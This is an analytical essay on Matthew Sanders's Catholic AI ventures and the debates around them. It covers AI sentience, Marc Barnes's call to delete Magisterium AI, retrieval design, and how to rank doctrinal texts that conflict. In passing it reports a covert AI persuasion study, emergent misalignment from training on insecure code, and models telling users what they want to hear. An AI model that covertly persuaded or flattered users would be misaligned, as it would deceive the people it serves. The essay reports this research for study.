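Sanders dislikes AI companions partly because, in his view, no one is on the other end. He holds that imitating an inner life doesn't prove that a machine has one, and on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2025 he explained why by distinguishing intelligence from sentience. He defined intelligence as having a model of the world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan, and he accepted that machines were already starting to show these. He listed subjective experience, awareness, emotions and memory as the hallmarks of sentience, and he wasn't convinced that any AI had even one of them.

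Sanders puts memory on both lists and doesn't explain the difference. A companion that brings up last week's quarrel has memory in the ordinary sense. If he means that it must remember the quarrel as something that happened to it, he is asking about subjective experience again.

He doubted that anyone could test for that. Models are very good at passing tests, and they have learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of feeling, so a model would produce a moving account of grief whether or not it felt any. Sanders has nevertheless called for "Theological Turing Tests", and he told Labenz that he was using his Builders AI Forum to get the Church's best minds to define consciousness, so that they could take part when other people design tests for it. The name is unfortunate, because a machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's,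 and Sanders says that such imitation proves nothing. A theological version would have to measure something else, and even a good definition of consciousness wouldn't provide a way to measure it.

Whether a machine could be conscious matters a great deal to Sanders because he believes that consciousness comes from God. In his view, a machine could be conscious only if God willed it. He didn't think a conscious machine would overthrow Christianity. He compared it to aliens landing, which would cause many believers a spiritual crisis but leave revelation unchanged. When Labenz asked about souls, Sanders pointed out that Thomas Aquinas thought animals had souls of a lesser kind, and allowed that an AI might have some kind of soul too. He said he would evangelize AIs if the Pope told him to.

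He expects AI to persuade many people very soon that it might be sentient, and he thinks the question will then come down to what each person believes. He expects some people to want to marry their AI companions. The Church would not recognize such a marriage, but he doesn't expect that to stop anyone.

That prediction makes it harder to follow his advice to give a seemingly sentient machine the benefit of the doubt. He compared this to a carpenter looking after his tools. But a carpenter doesn't hold conversations with his tools, and being considerate to an AI companion helps make it feel like a friend. A careful person could avoid cruelty to machines without looking to them for company, though this might be hard for someone who is lonely.

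Proof that AI companions were conscious would not justify them either. A companion that exists to please one user, can't leave and never needs care would still require very little of that user, and someone would have to find out whether it was willing to play that role.

### The digital front porch

Sanders offers Magisterium AI as a different use of the same technology. He calls it a "digital front porch", where a stranger can ask about the faith without coming inside. It should answer the question and then send the person to a parish, which is why he also calls it an "off-ramp". He says it "cannot baptize, consecrate, or absolve", so anyone who decides to become Catholic still has to find a priest. He told Shiner that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history".

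Privacy is the most convincing part of the idea. According to Sanders, some of the people who write to Longbeard would never have visited a parish or approached a priest, but felt safe putting hard questions to a computer. This is easy to believe, since a divorced woman who wants to know whether she may receive Communion might well prefer to type the question first. People also confide in AI companions because they expect no judgment, so the difference between a companion and the evangelizing chatbot has to come from what the user does next.

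Sanders tells of a young software developer from Brazil who began using Magisterium AI to challenge it. After "many long conversations" about the Eucharist, the Pope's authority and the role of Mary, the developer came to think that the Church might be right. By December 2025 he had entered the programme that prepares adults to become Catholics, and Longbeard had hired him.

Sanders also says the chatbot reaches users in more than 165 countries and 50 languages. In July 2025 the company claimed up to 100,000 monthly users, according to Brasch's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* in The Washington Post. That would be about one user for every 14,000 Catholics in the world. The blurb for a May 2026 interview, *He Made ChatGPT Learn Everything About Catholicism* (2026), mentions "millions of users" without giving a period, so the figure may include everyone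 who has ever tried the service.

None of these numbers measures conversion or religious practice. A country counts once one person there logs in. Many users were already Catholic, such as priests looking for homily material and catechists planning lessons. The testimonies are skewed because people who read a few answers and lose interest don't send emails the way grateful converts do. A testimony also can't show whether the person would have converted anyway. The Brazilian developer spent hours arguing about the Eucharist, and someone that curious might have gone to a priest or a library instead.

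Longbeard could find out more at little expense. It could show local Mass times to a random half of the users who agree to take part, then ask all of them a few months later whether they had gone to Mass. Dioceses could ask new converts what first brought them to the Church.

### The case for deleting it

Marc Barnes, the editor of the Catholic magazine New Polity, thinks Sanders's chatbot should be deleted, and said so in *Delete Magisterium AI* just after Christmas 2025. Sanders published a response, and in January 2026 the two debated on The Faith & AI Project Podcast's *Can Catholics Talk to Chatbots?* (2026). According to the podcast, Sanders defended his chatbot as a tool that points people back to sources and doesn't replace teachers, pastors or the Church's living authority. Sanders (2025) had already answered some similar worries from another Catholic critic, Lily Abadal, in *In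 Defense of Catholic AI*, the day after her essay appeared.

Barnes's main charge is that talking to a chatbot is irrational because it means trying to converse with something that cannot converse. In his view, knowing that it's a machine doesn't excuse the user, just as knowing that the Golden Calf was a statue wouldn't have excused an Israelite for worshipping it. *In Defense of AI Chatbots*, a reply to Barnes on the site of the magazine *New Polity*, explains that, for Barnes, conversation exists to bring one mind into communion with another, so conversation with a chatbot, which has no mind, must always fail.

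Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026 observed that artificial imitation of friendly human speech can be "engaging and at times genuinely helpful", and several Catholic developers took this as approval. In New Polity's *On the Papal Endorsement of Chatbots*, Barnes replied that observing a benefit isn't the same as giving permission. He also showed that the French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese versions are closer to "even useful", and that the ones he quotes in full use the phrase in the same sentence as a warning about the illusion of a relationship. He is persuasive on both points. But he gave up part of his earlier argument, admitting that a user can resist the illusion and treat the chatbot as a collection of moving parts, and that he should have said so earlier.

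This is a big concession, because if someone can put a question to a chatbot without entering into a conversation, then using one isn't irrational in itself. What matters is how strongly the design encourages the illusion. Longbeard is open to criticism here. Barnes reports that Magisterium AI wished him a good morning and, when he asked what God wanted from his life, said it hoped he would find peace, though nobody was hoping anything. The company could remove the greetings and good wishes without losing any theology.

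Barnes's argument about witness is better. He says that Christians hand on the faith as testimony, from the people who saw and touched Jesus to the people who believed them, so anyone who teaches it is also saying "I believe". When a chatbot explains the Eucharist, no one is testifying. Sanders gives a partial answer in his letter to Abadal, where he writes "We are not trying to be the encounter" and calls the chatbot a signpost. That answer covers only the passages the chatbot cites. If it sends a reader to Augustine, then Augustine is the witness, as he would be in a library, but no one believed the sentences the chatbot writes between citations when it produced them.

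Sanders's own view of love also counts against his call, in the same letter, for "tireless, 24/7 digital missionaries". A missionary is a witness, and if a model cannot love because it has nothing to lay down, it cannot be a witness either. (The word "martyr" comes from the Greek for witness.) Barnes still hasn't shown that Longbeard must delete its chatbot, because a signpost doesn't need to believe anything.

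The complaint about probability is much weaker. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, so Barnes says that even its correct answers are only probably right, like a dice roll that happens to land on six every time. Sanders replies that human catechists make mistakes too, and claims that Magisterium AI is more faithful to Church teaching than the average layperson and many clergy. He gives no test results for this in the letter. But Barnes says explicitly that he isn't complaining about wrong answers, and it's hard to see what a user loses if the answers really are always correct. Barnes also dislikes the chatbot's advice to ask a human when in doubt, but a sensible catechist gives the same advice about hard cases.

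Barnes then notes that Catholics have made their own newspapers, radio, television and websites while faith has declined in America and Europe, and that the Church has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, where new media arrived latest. This is a correlation, and wealth, schooling, family size and many other things also changed in those centuries. Barnes allows that Catholic media may have slowed the decline. His positive example has the same problem. He attributes a recent revival among young men to the shock of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk's assassination, mostly because the revival came afterward.

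Barnes can still reasonably ask for "some singular shred of evidence" that Catholic AI will do better than Catholic television did. Sanders told Labenz that the Church had been quick to adopt printing, radio and television and was slow only with the internet. That history reflects well on the Church's openness, but it doesn't show how many people those media converted. Barnes notes that radio and television also had promising audience figures.

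Finally, Barnes distrusts Sanders's claim that Catholics have no choice, because Sanders sells the Catholic option, which gave Barnes only ten free questions. Barnes lives in a community where most young people have no smartphone, and he says they don't miss having one because they have dances, feast days and friends nearby. The community looks a lot like the golden path as Sanders first described it.

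But Barnes's town is little help to someone who lives elsewhere and is already asking ChatGPT about God. Sanders writes that for most people online, the alternative to Magisterium AI is a secular chatbot, not an hour with a priest. This is his strongest reply, and it justifies offering a better source to people who will ask a machine anyway. He is less convincing when he adds that the world is short of priests. Every convert who moves from the chatbot to a parish will need a priest to hear his confession, so a successful chatbot would make the shortage worse.

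### Where the off-ramp leads

Sanders says that Longbeard doesn't optimize for engagement, while secular companies want people chatting for hours. Yet the Brazilian convert he describes had many long conversations with the chatbot. Time spent chatting is therefore a poor test of a chatbot by itself, and Sanders would do better to judge the product by how it affects its users' lives. That is harder to measure, and any company could claim that its own long chats do users good.

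Longbeard expected plain questions about doctrine when it launched the chatbot in 2023, but Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that people very quickly began describing what was going on in their lives and asking what the Church would say to them. The chatbot handled this so badly that the company considered shutting it down. Longbeard decided that users would only go back to ChatGPT, so it kept the chatbot and added papal homilies and addresses to the library to help it apply doctrine to particular lives. That was a reasonable decision, but it made a research tool better at responding to people's troubles, whereas a strict off-ramp would have given them a short answer and the phone number of a parish.

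The demand isn't limited to Catholics. Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance, experts warn of emotional dependency* describes a 2026 report on people who consult AI about relationships, grief, morality and the meaning of life. Someone who gets a wise and kind answer about his marriage at midnight has good reason to come back the next night, even if the answer recommends a priest.

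Longbeard's planned language model, Ephrem, fits the idea of an off-ramp even less well. Sanders compares it to JARVIS, the computerized butler in the Iron Man films, and wants it to store a family's calendar, emails, health records and financial documents on a device at home. It might save its owner hours of screen time, but he would consult it all day.

Longbeard has promoted Ephrem as "putting a saint in your pocket". The slogan may only mean that good advice is close at hand, but Catholic Futurist's *Building Magisterium AI*, an interview with Sanders, includes a chapter on a future of "chatting" with AIs of the saints. Catholics believe that the saints are alive with God and that anyone can ask for their prayers. A chatbot playing Saint Augustine would reply immediately in words, unlike the saint, and a user could easily come to prefer it to asking for his prayers.

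## Values in AI models, misinformation and the Church's library

Sanders told a gathering of European bishops in Rome that whoever shapes AI will shape "the anthropology of the next generation", meaning its idea of what a human being is. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) reported the speech. He bases this argument on training data. In December 2025 he told his London audience that secular models were trained on the entire internet, including Shakespeare and Scripture but also every conspiracy theory and Reddit thread. When these models reason, he said, they use "the statistical average of the internet".

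Sanders's premise that a model's opinions are an average of the internet was never quite right. After a model has learned from internet text, its developers train it further to answer in the ways they prefer, so its opinions also depend a good deal on the company. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that Longbeard tried an early Google model and dropped it because it refused to answer some questions about Church teaching. A model that averaged the internet would have answered them. Anthropic says it wants its model, Claude, to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", a phrase that got a laugh when Father Jean Gové presented it at a conference in Rome in March 2026, according to Catholic Review. If companies choose their models' values this deliberately, that weakens Sanders's premise but strengthens his conclusion about whoever shapes AI.

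It's less clear that the companies' choices go against Catholics. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that nearly every model tested had a positive bias towards Catholicism. A Polish study, *Głoszenie prawdy o małżeństwie w erze AI* ("Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the age of AI"), gives Sanders more support. It compared chatbots' answers with what the Polish bishops want engaged couples to learn, and 66.3% of the answers fell into the two lowest categories for conformity. The chatbots did better on openness between partners than on what the Church forbids. Both results can be true, because many people admire the Church but ignore its rules about sex, and the models learned from what people write.

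Wenxin, a Chinese model, was the most faithful in the Polish study. Sanders also mentioned a test of fidelity to Protestant Christianity in which another Chinese model, DeepSeek, ranked first. A model's accuracy about a faith therefore seems to depend little on its makers' beliefs.

The next generation's idea of the person would change only if users also absorbed the models' values. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Sanders is worried about slower, less open influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, a chatbot covertly argued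 against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

This is some evidence against the quiet influence that Sanders fears, though an opinion on one policy is much narrower than an idea of what a person is. A child who asks a chatbot about everything from the age of eight probably also has fewer settled opinions than an adult with a view on economic policy, and will be asking for much longer than eight weeks. The finding is more encouraging for Sanders's own product, because a chatbot that openly argues for Catholicism is closer to the kind of persuasion that worked. That is also a reason to examine it as closely as he examines Silicon Valley's chatbots.

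### Invented answers, biased data and digital serfs

Sanders started Magisterium AI after he found that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions, and that it sometimes made up answers and didn't cite sources. The anthropologist Beth Singler told Scientific American that arranging words by probability is "not the same as understanding and explaining a doctrine". At the 2025 Builders AI Forum, Sanders warned that without the Church's guidance, AI could do great harm by "amplifying confusion and despair", according to USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI*.

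He also worries about biased data, for example in policing and health care. If police patrol one district more heavily, they record more arrests there, and a system that learns from those records will tend to send them back. Baggot raised a similar concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, saying that AI systems now influence who gets a job or a loan and who seems capable of reform after a crime. He thinks using them tempts institutions to define people by their past. A police chief can learn why this is unjust from a library of encyclicals, but can't use it to correct the arrest records.

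Sanders's last worry is about power. If three or four companies own the best models, he says, everyone else becomes a "digital serf" who hands over data and then buys it back as a service, on moral terms that the companies set. He told Labenz that he wouldn't trust OpenAI with the details of his whole life, partly because the government could demand them. He added that putting this much power in a few hands sounded like something the devil would do if he were trying to end the world. He applies subsidiarity to the problem, arguing that people should be able to own an AI as well as rent one. In his May 2026 lecture, published by Together for the Common Good, he said that countries without their own AI would similarly depend on Washington or Beijing.

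### From the scanner to the filter

Longbeard's answer to these problems is a set of products, each of which supplies the next. A woman nursing her dying mother, for example, might want to know whether her mother's pain has any meaning.

The process begins in Rome at the Alexandria Digitization Hub, which Longbeard runs with the Pontifical Gregorian University and piloted with the Pontifical Oriental Institute. Robotic scanners there turn and photograph the pages of old books. Sanders says nobody has opened some of these books in a hundred years. One of them might contain a Syriac sermon about Mary at the foot of the Cross.

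Vulgate AI turns the photographs into text and then into what Sanders calls a "vector map". In systems of this kind, software gives each passage a long list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. The woman's question gets a list too, so a search can find the sermon even if it is in another language and never uses the word "suffering". China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Father Kenny Ang, a theologian in Rome, compared this with the Index Thomisticus, a computerized index to Thomas Aquinas. He said the index helps scholars find particular terms, while AI could find discussions of an idea without the exact keywords. Scholars can also upload their own libraries to Vulgate for it to translate and summarize, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*.

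Magisterium AI then uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model fetches passages from a chosen library and then answers from them. The woman might get a paragraph that draws on the sermon and on John Paul II's 1984 letter about suffering, with citations so she can read both. Sanders says Longbeard tells every user, "Never take an AI's word on faith alone." The library has grown from about 600 documents at launch to more than 32,000, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*.

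Ephrem is meant to run on a computer in her home. If she asked a question it couldn't answer, perhaps about her mother's treatment, it would remove her name and location, send the question to a larger commercial model, and check the reply against the Catholic library. In Sanders's example, the larger model's reply suggests that suffering is meaningless and that people should eliminate it at all costs. Ephrem flags this and adds that, in Catholic tradition, suffering can be "redemptive and united to the Cross".

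This last step would be difficult to get right. Even without a name, a rare cancer, an age and a list of drugs can identify a patient, and the larger model needs those details to give a useful answer. The example also makes the filter's job look too easy. A commercial model is more likely to explain how morphine works and add that people find different meanings in illness. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allows painkillers for the dying even at the risk of shortening life, provided nobody intends the death. If Ephrem answered advice about morphine with a paragraph on redemptive suffering, it would misrepresent the Church and might leave the mother in pain.

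The scanners, Vulgate and Magisterium AI all exist. The Catholic Herald (2026) has agreed to let Vulgate index its archive, which includes work by Chesterton and Tolkien, and the prayer app Hallow uses Magisterium AI to answer its users' questions about the faith. Ephrem is not yet available to the public. Longbeard promised it for 2026 on a version of its website, and Forbes now gives 2027. So nobody can yet use the private home device or the filter, the parts of the chain that would do most to counter concentrated power.

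Sanders hopes the chain will take the "toil" out of study and leave the "fruit". Priests would find passages from the Church Fathers for their homilies, and catechists would get help explaining hard doctrines. He imagines other developers using Longbeard's tools to build apps, such as one that teaches schoolchildren Latin and another for canon lawyers. The hope is most convincing for scholars, who would treat a search result as a lead and read the page itself. A catechist with ten minutes before class is less likely to check. Sanders lists catechesis among the things that must remain human, so the chatbot can help her prepare the lesson but shouldn't give it.

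### The model under the library

Forbes reported in May 2026 that Magisterium AI relies on Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models. Longbeard has changed the underlying model several times, and in November 2025 Sanders said it was using an open one. In a post about a 2026 conference for Catholic educators, Longbeard said that a secular AI with a "Catholic wrapper" isn't enough, and that Magisterium AI is "trained exclusively on authoritative Church documents". If Forbes is right, that description is wrong, and Magisterium AI is itself a secular model with a wrapper, though an unusually thorough one. Google and OpenAI trained the models on much else, and Longbeard gives them Church documents when a user asks a question.

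*Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) gives some idea of how much difference the wrapper makes. Early that year, Ang put three hard questions to Magisterium AI and its rivals. One was about medieval popes who had allowed certain abbots, who were priests but not bishops, to ordain their own monks. ChatGPT's answer was that such ordinations would be invalid, though the Church has never said this of the ones those popes authorized. Magisterium AI's answer was better. Ang found its explanation, that the popes were meeting the needs of monasteries, plausible, but the only source it cited was the Code of Canon Law.

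That explanation probably came from the underlying model. A curated library controls an answer well when a passage in it settles the question, but otherwise the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. This happens most with the personal questions that Longbeard's users turned out to ask, because Church texts don't discuss the people in a particular user's life, such as this woman's mother.

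Sanders largely agrees, which is why he wants his own model. Longbeard first tried fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. He told Labenz that fine-tuning the model "cut it off at the knees" and that the results didn't hold up on rare questions. He thinks a commercial model contains many competing value systems and selects the one it predicts the user wants to hear, so it might be faithful 99% of the time and then produce something crazy. Labenz had reason to sympathize, because he had co-authored a paper in which training models on insecure code or bad medical advice made them malicious in unrelated conversations.

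In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. This worked better than training on cases like the test itself, which didn't improve separate audits. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

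Sanders concludes that Longbeard must train Ephrem from scratch. Longbeard uses outside data as well as Catholic texts, because a model needs enormous amounts of text to learn to reason and to handle many languages. It then trains the model to rely on the Catholic texts for its beliefs. Sanders calls this "a messy process". The outside data can bring in values, and ordinary Korean prose brings in far more than mathematics or computer code. Sanders said that Ephrem 2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, was 50% better than the next comparable model on a fidelity test written by Longbeard.

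### Texts that disagree

Sanders believes the Church has a technical advantage over Silicon Valley because its texts are "radically consistent". He says they don't contradict one another, so a small model can learn from them efficiently. He told Labenz that Longbeard might work out "the fundamental math of the Catholic faith" and use it to check every answer.

The death penalty is a difficult case for Sanders's mathematical check. Until 2018, paragraph 2267 of the Catechism accepted execution when it was the only way to protect people from an aggressor, though it said such cases were very rare. Pope Francis's revision calls the death penalty "inadmissible". The Vatican presents this as a development of doctrine and not a contradiction, and a theologian may well accept that. But software that gave the two versions equal weight would find both a yes and a no to the same question. In ordinary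 formal logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the check would approve every answer.

A system therefore has to determine which text governs. Ang proposes three priorities: recency, authority and form. Recency puts the revised paragraph ahead of the old one. Authority limits recency, since a minor theologian writing last year shouldn't outrank Aquinas. Form matters because a truth can outlast its original wording. In 2023 a user asked why women can't be priests, and Magisterium AI quoted a line from the *Summa Theologiae* about women being in a "state of subjection". The quotation was real and the source was eminent, but Ang considers the answer theologically inadequate. Longbeard has since fixed the problem.

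These priorities are hard to turn into code. A programmer might rank an encyclical above a remark to journalists on a plane, but Ang points out that a pope could in principle teach infallibly at a press conference if he meant to.

Magisterium AI gave a good answer when Ang asked it about the death penalty. It noted that Aquinas was writing in the 13th century and explained how the doctrine had developed. ChatGPT gave a comparable answer. But Ang quoted both Aquinas and the revised Catechism and asked how to reconcile them, so the system didn't have to identify the conflict itself. A better test would be to ask whether a Catholic judge may sentence a murderer to death, without mentioning either text.

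The Church's texts disagree with one another, but unlike the internet, the Church has a recognized authority that can say which of them stand. This is an advantage, though a different one from the one Sanders claims.

### Who chooses the texts

Longbeard decides what goes into the library, and those decisions can change what a user takes to be Church teaching. In Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a columnist describes asking Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The chatbot replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women can't be ordained deacons, and it relied on two articles from a conservative academic journal. The columnist says that the question is still open and that the chatbot presented opinion as fact. The columnist has a point of view, but also praises the chatbot's answers on several other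 disputed subjects. A product named after the Church's teaching authority should make it obvious when it is quoting a professor, so the complaint about sources is fair.

Leaving out the professors isn't the solution. Ang argues that official documents alone can't answer many questions about Scripture or history, and the same complaint appeared in over 6% of the user feedback he saw. Some users want to choose the sources themselves. When Ang told the system to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican's 2023 document on blessings, it kept citing the document.

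Subsidiarity leaves these choices to families only where they are competent to make them. A family is competent to look after its own health records, so the principle supports keeping them at home, as Ephrem would. But Catholics believe that deciding what the Church teaches belongs to the Pope and the bishops, not to families or software companies. Longbeard has a scholarly advisory board, and Sanders says the company has worked with bishops' conferences around the world. Advice from good scholars is useful, but it doesn't make a private company answerable to a bishop.

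Longbeard's business plans could add to the problem. Sanders told Labenz that in the long run he expects to rely less on subscriptions than on recommending other publishers' books and videos alongside the chatbot's answers. He says the answers will still come from Longbeard's library, but the company that tells readers what the Church teaches would also earn money from recommending what they read and watch. And if a thousand Catholic apps run on Longbeard's engine, as Sanders hopes, one mistake in the library could appear in all of them.

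Magisterium AI has had few independent tests so far. In 2023 The Pillar's *Theology and the machine* compared its answers with those of human experts, including a canon lawyer from the Diocese of Fargo. National Review reported that the final score was "not kind to the computer", but the product was only months old. Ang's more recent study is mostly favourable, but it used only three questions, and he drew partly on confidential material from Longbeard.

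Researchers have since built larger tests. *FaithfulBench* (2026) includes 76 Catholic scenarios, each linked to a specific passage in the Catechism. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) scored 14 models on 120 scenarios about doctrine and pastoral advice, and marked them down for blurring the differences between Christian traditions. It also compared raw models with the same models under various instructions, which comes close to measuring how much a wrapper achieves. Longbeard could publish Magisterium AI's scores on both tests alongside those of its underlying models.

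Even a perfect score would do little for the next generation's idea of the person if most of that generation used something else. Ang reports that 510,173 people used Magisterium AI at least once between its launch and April 2025, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Sanders also told Labenz that the big labs avoid training models in ethics because nobody can agree on whose ethics to use, and that they should train models to understand human flourishing instead. People agree about that much more easily, he said, giving the examples of having a mother and father in your life and getting a good education.

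They agree because the examples are so general. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave an unhappy marriage for her children's sake already knows that parents are good for children. She wants to know what to do when two good things conflict. A Catholic and a secular counsellor might both appeal to flourishing and give her opposite advice, and the lab would still have to decide which counsellor its model should sound like.
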